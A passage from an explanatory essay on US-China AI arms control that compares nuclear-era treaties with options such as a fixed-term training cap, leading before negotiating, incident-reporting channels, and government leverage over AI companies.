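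The plan offers the leading country a way to resume development and gives the trailing country some assurance that the rules will not keep it behind. But companies that expected the cap to end could prepare to increase training suddenly, and Finke expects them to work hard to meet the organisation's conditions regardless of their purpose. If the parties could not switch off each other's data centres, a violator would mainly risk its reputation.

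Nuclear arms control has precedents for and against a fixed term. The Interim Agreement of 1972 expired after five years, but both superpowers kept observing its limits while they negotiated another treaty. New START expired in 2026 with no successor.

### Leading first

Some Americans would rather secure a lead before bargaining. In 2024, for example, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would offer its rivals a deal from a position of strength. The side in the lead could also use its advantage to slow down and make its own systems safer.

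In 1963 the United States had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union had roughly 4,000. That lead did not persuade Moscow to accept limits on its forces. Khrushchev refused even one inspection, and his government rejected a proposed freeze on missiles and bombers in 1964. The two countries agreed only to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. The Soviet Union then spent the rest of the decade catching up.

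By 1972 the Soviet Union had more missile launchers than the United States, and the two countries agreed to limit both launchers and missile defences. They did not limit multiple warheads, in which the Americans were still ahead. This suggests that a country that is ahead is reluctant to limit its advantage, and that a country that is behind will not accept an agreement that keeps it there. But satellites had also improved since 1963, and Congress had turned against missile defence, so parity does not fully explain the agreement.

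Supporters of leading first have a better example in 1987, when Gorbachev agreed to destroy far more missiles than Reagan did. By then, many Soviet leaders had concluded that their country could not afford to keep competing. But the United States had taken four decades to reach that point, and a new Soviet leader with different ideas had come to power.

The American lead in AI is much shorter. Finke assumes it is about seven months. If American laboratories halved their pace to work on safety while Chinese laboratories continued at full speed, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear after 14 months.

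AI might still differ from nuclear weapons if a lead of a few months could become permanent. But then the leader would have little need to bargain, and its rival would have a reason for sabotage. The strategy works best with a lead large enough to convince Beijing that it cannot catch up, but not so threatening that Beijing would take great risks to prevent it. Nobody knows whether such a lead exists, or how either government would recognise it.

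People in this dispute often combine the options. According to Roytburg, Amodei called at the UN Security Council in September 2026 for small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, followed by systems to verify them. Bessent negotiated the incident channel and also said, in the interview about Shenzhen, that American laboratories must keep their lead.

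### Companies between the governments

Kennedy could stop American nuclear tests by giving an order, because the government owned the bombs and the test sites. Companies own the most advanced AI models, so a president who promises China limits on those models also needs a way to make the companies comply.

The American government has shown that it can act quickly. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the government restricted foreign access to it, and the company withdrew the model from public use. The government later lifted the restriction on Fable 5 but reserved the more capable Mythos 5 for approved American users. It also reviews models before release under a system that the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* calls nominally "voluntary".

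These powers concern who may use a finished model. A cap on training would have to bind companies during development, which a voluntary review cannot do. Congress would probably have to pass a law, which the companies could lobby against and a later Congress could repeal. The Chinese Communist Party can give its companies orders more easily, but Americans would find it harder to learn whether the companies had obeyed.

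Even the incident channel depends on companies, because Washington can't warn Beijing until a laboratory notices a problem and tells the government. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face eight days after the last event METR's investigators examined. A 2025 California law gave large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union promised in 1971 to report nuclear incidents to each other immediately. Open models make this harder because a Chinese laboratory may never hear about an accident involving a copy someone downloaded abroad.

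Companies can also act before governments do. In September 2026 Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, although he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman said OpenAI was slowing down too, and told the Security Council that the company had done so before. These decisions resemble the unwritten halt to nuclear testing that began in 1958 and lasted until the Soviet Union decided to test again. Either company could drop its promise the next day, and Chinese officials could not prevent it, so a voluntary slowdown gives American negotiators little to offer in return for Chinese restraint.
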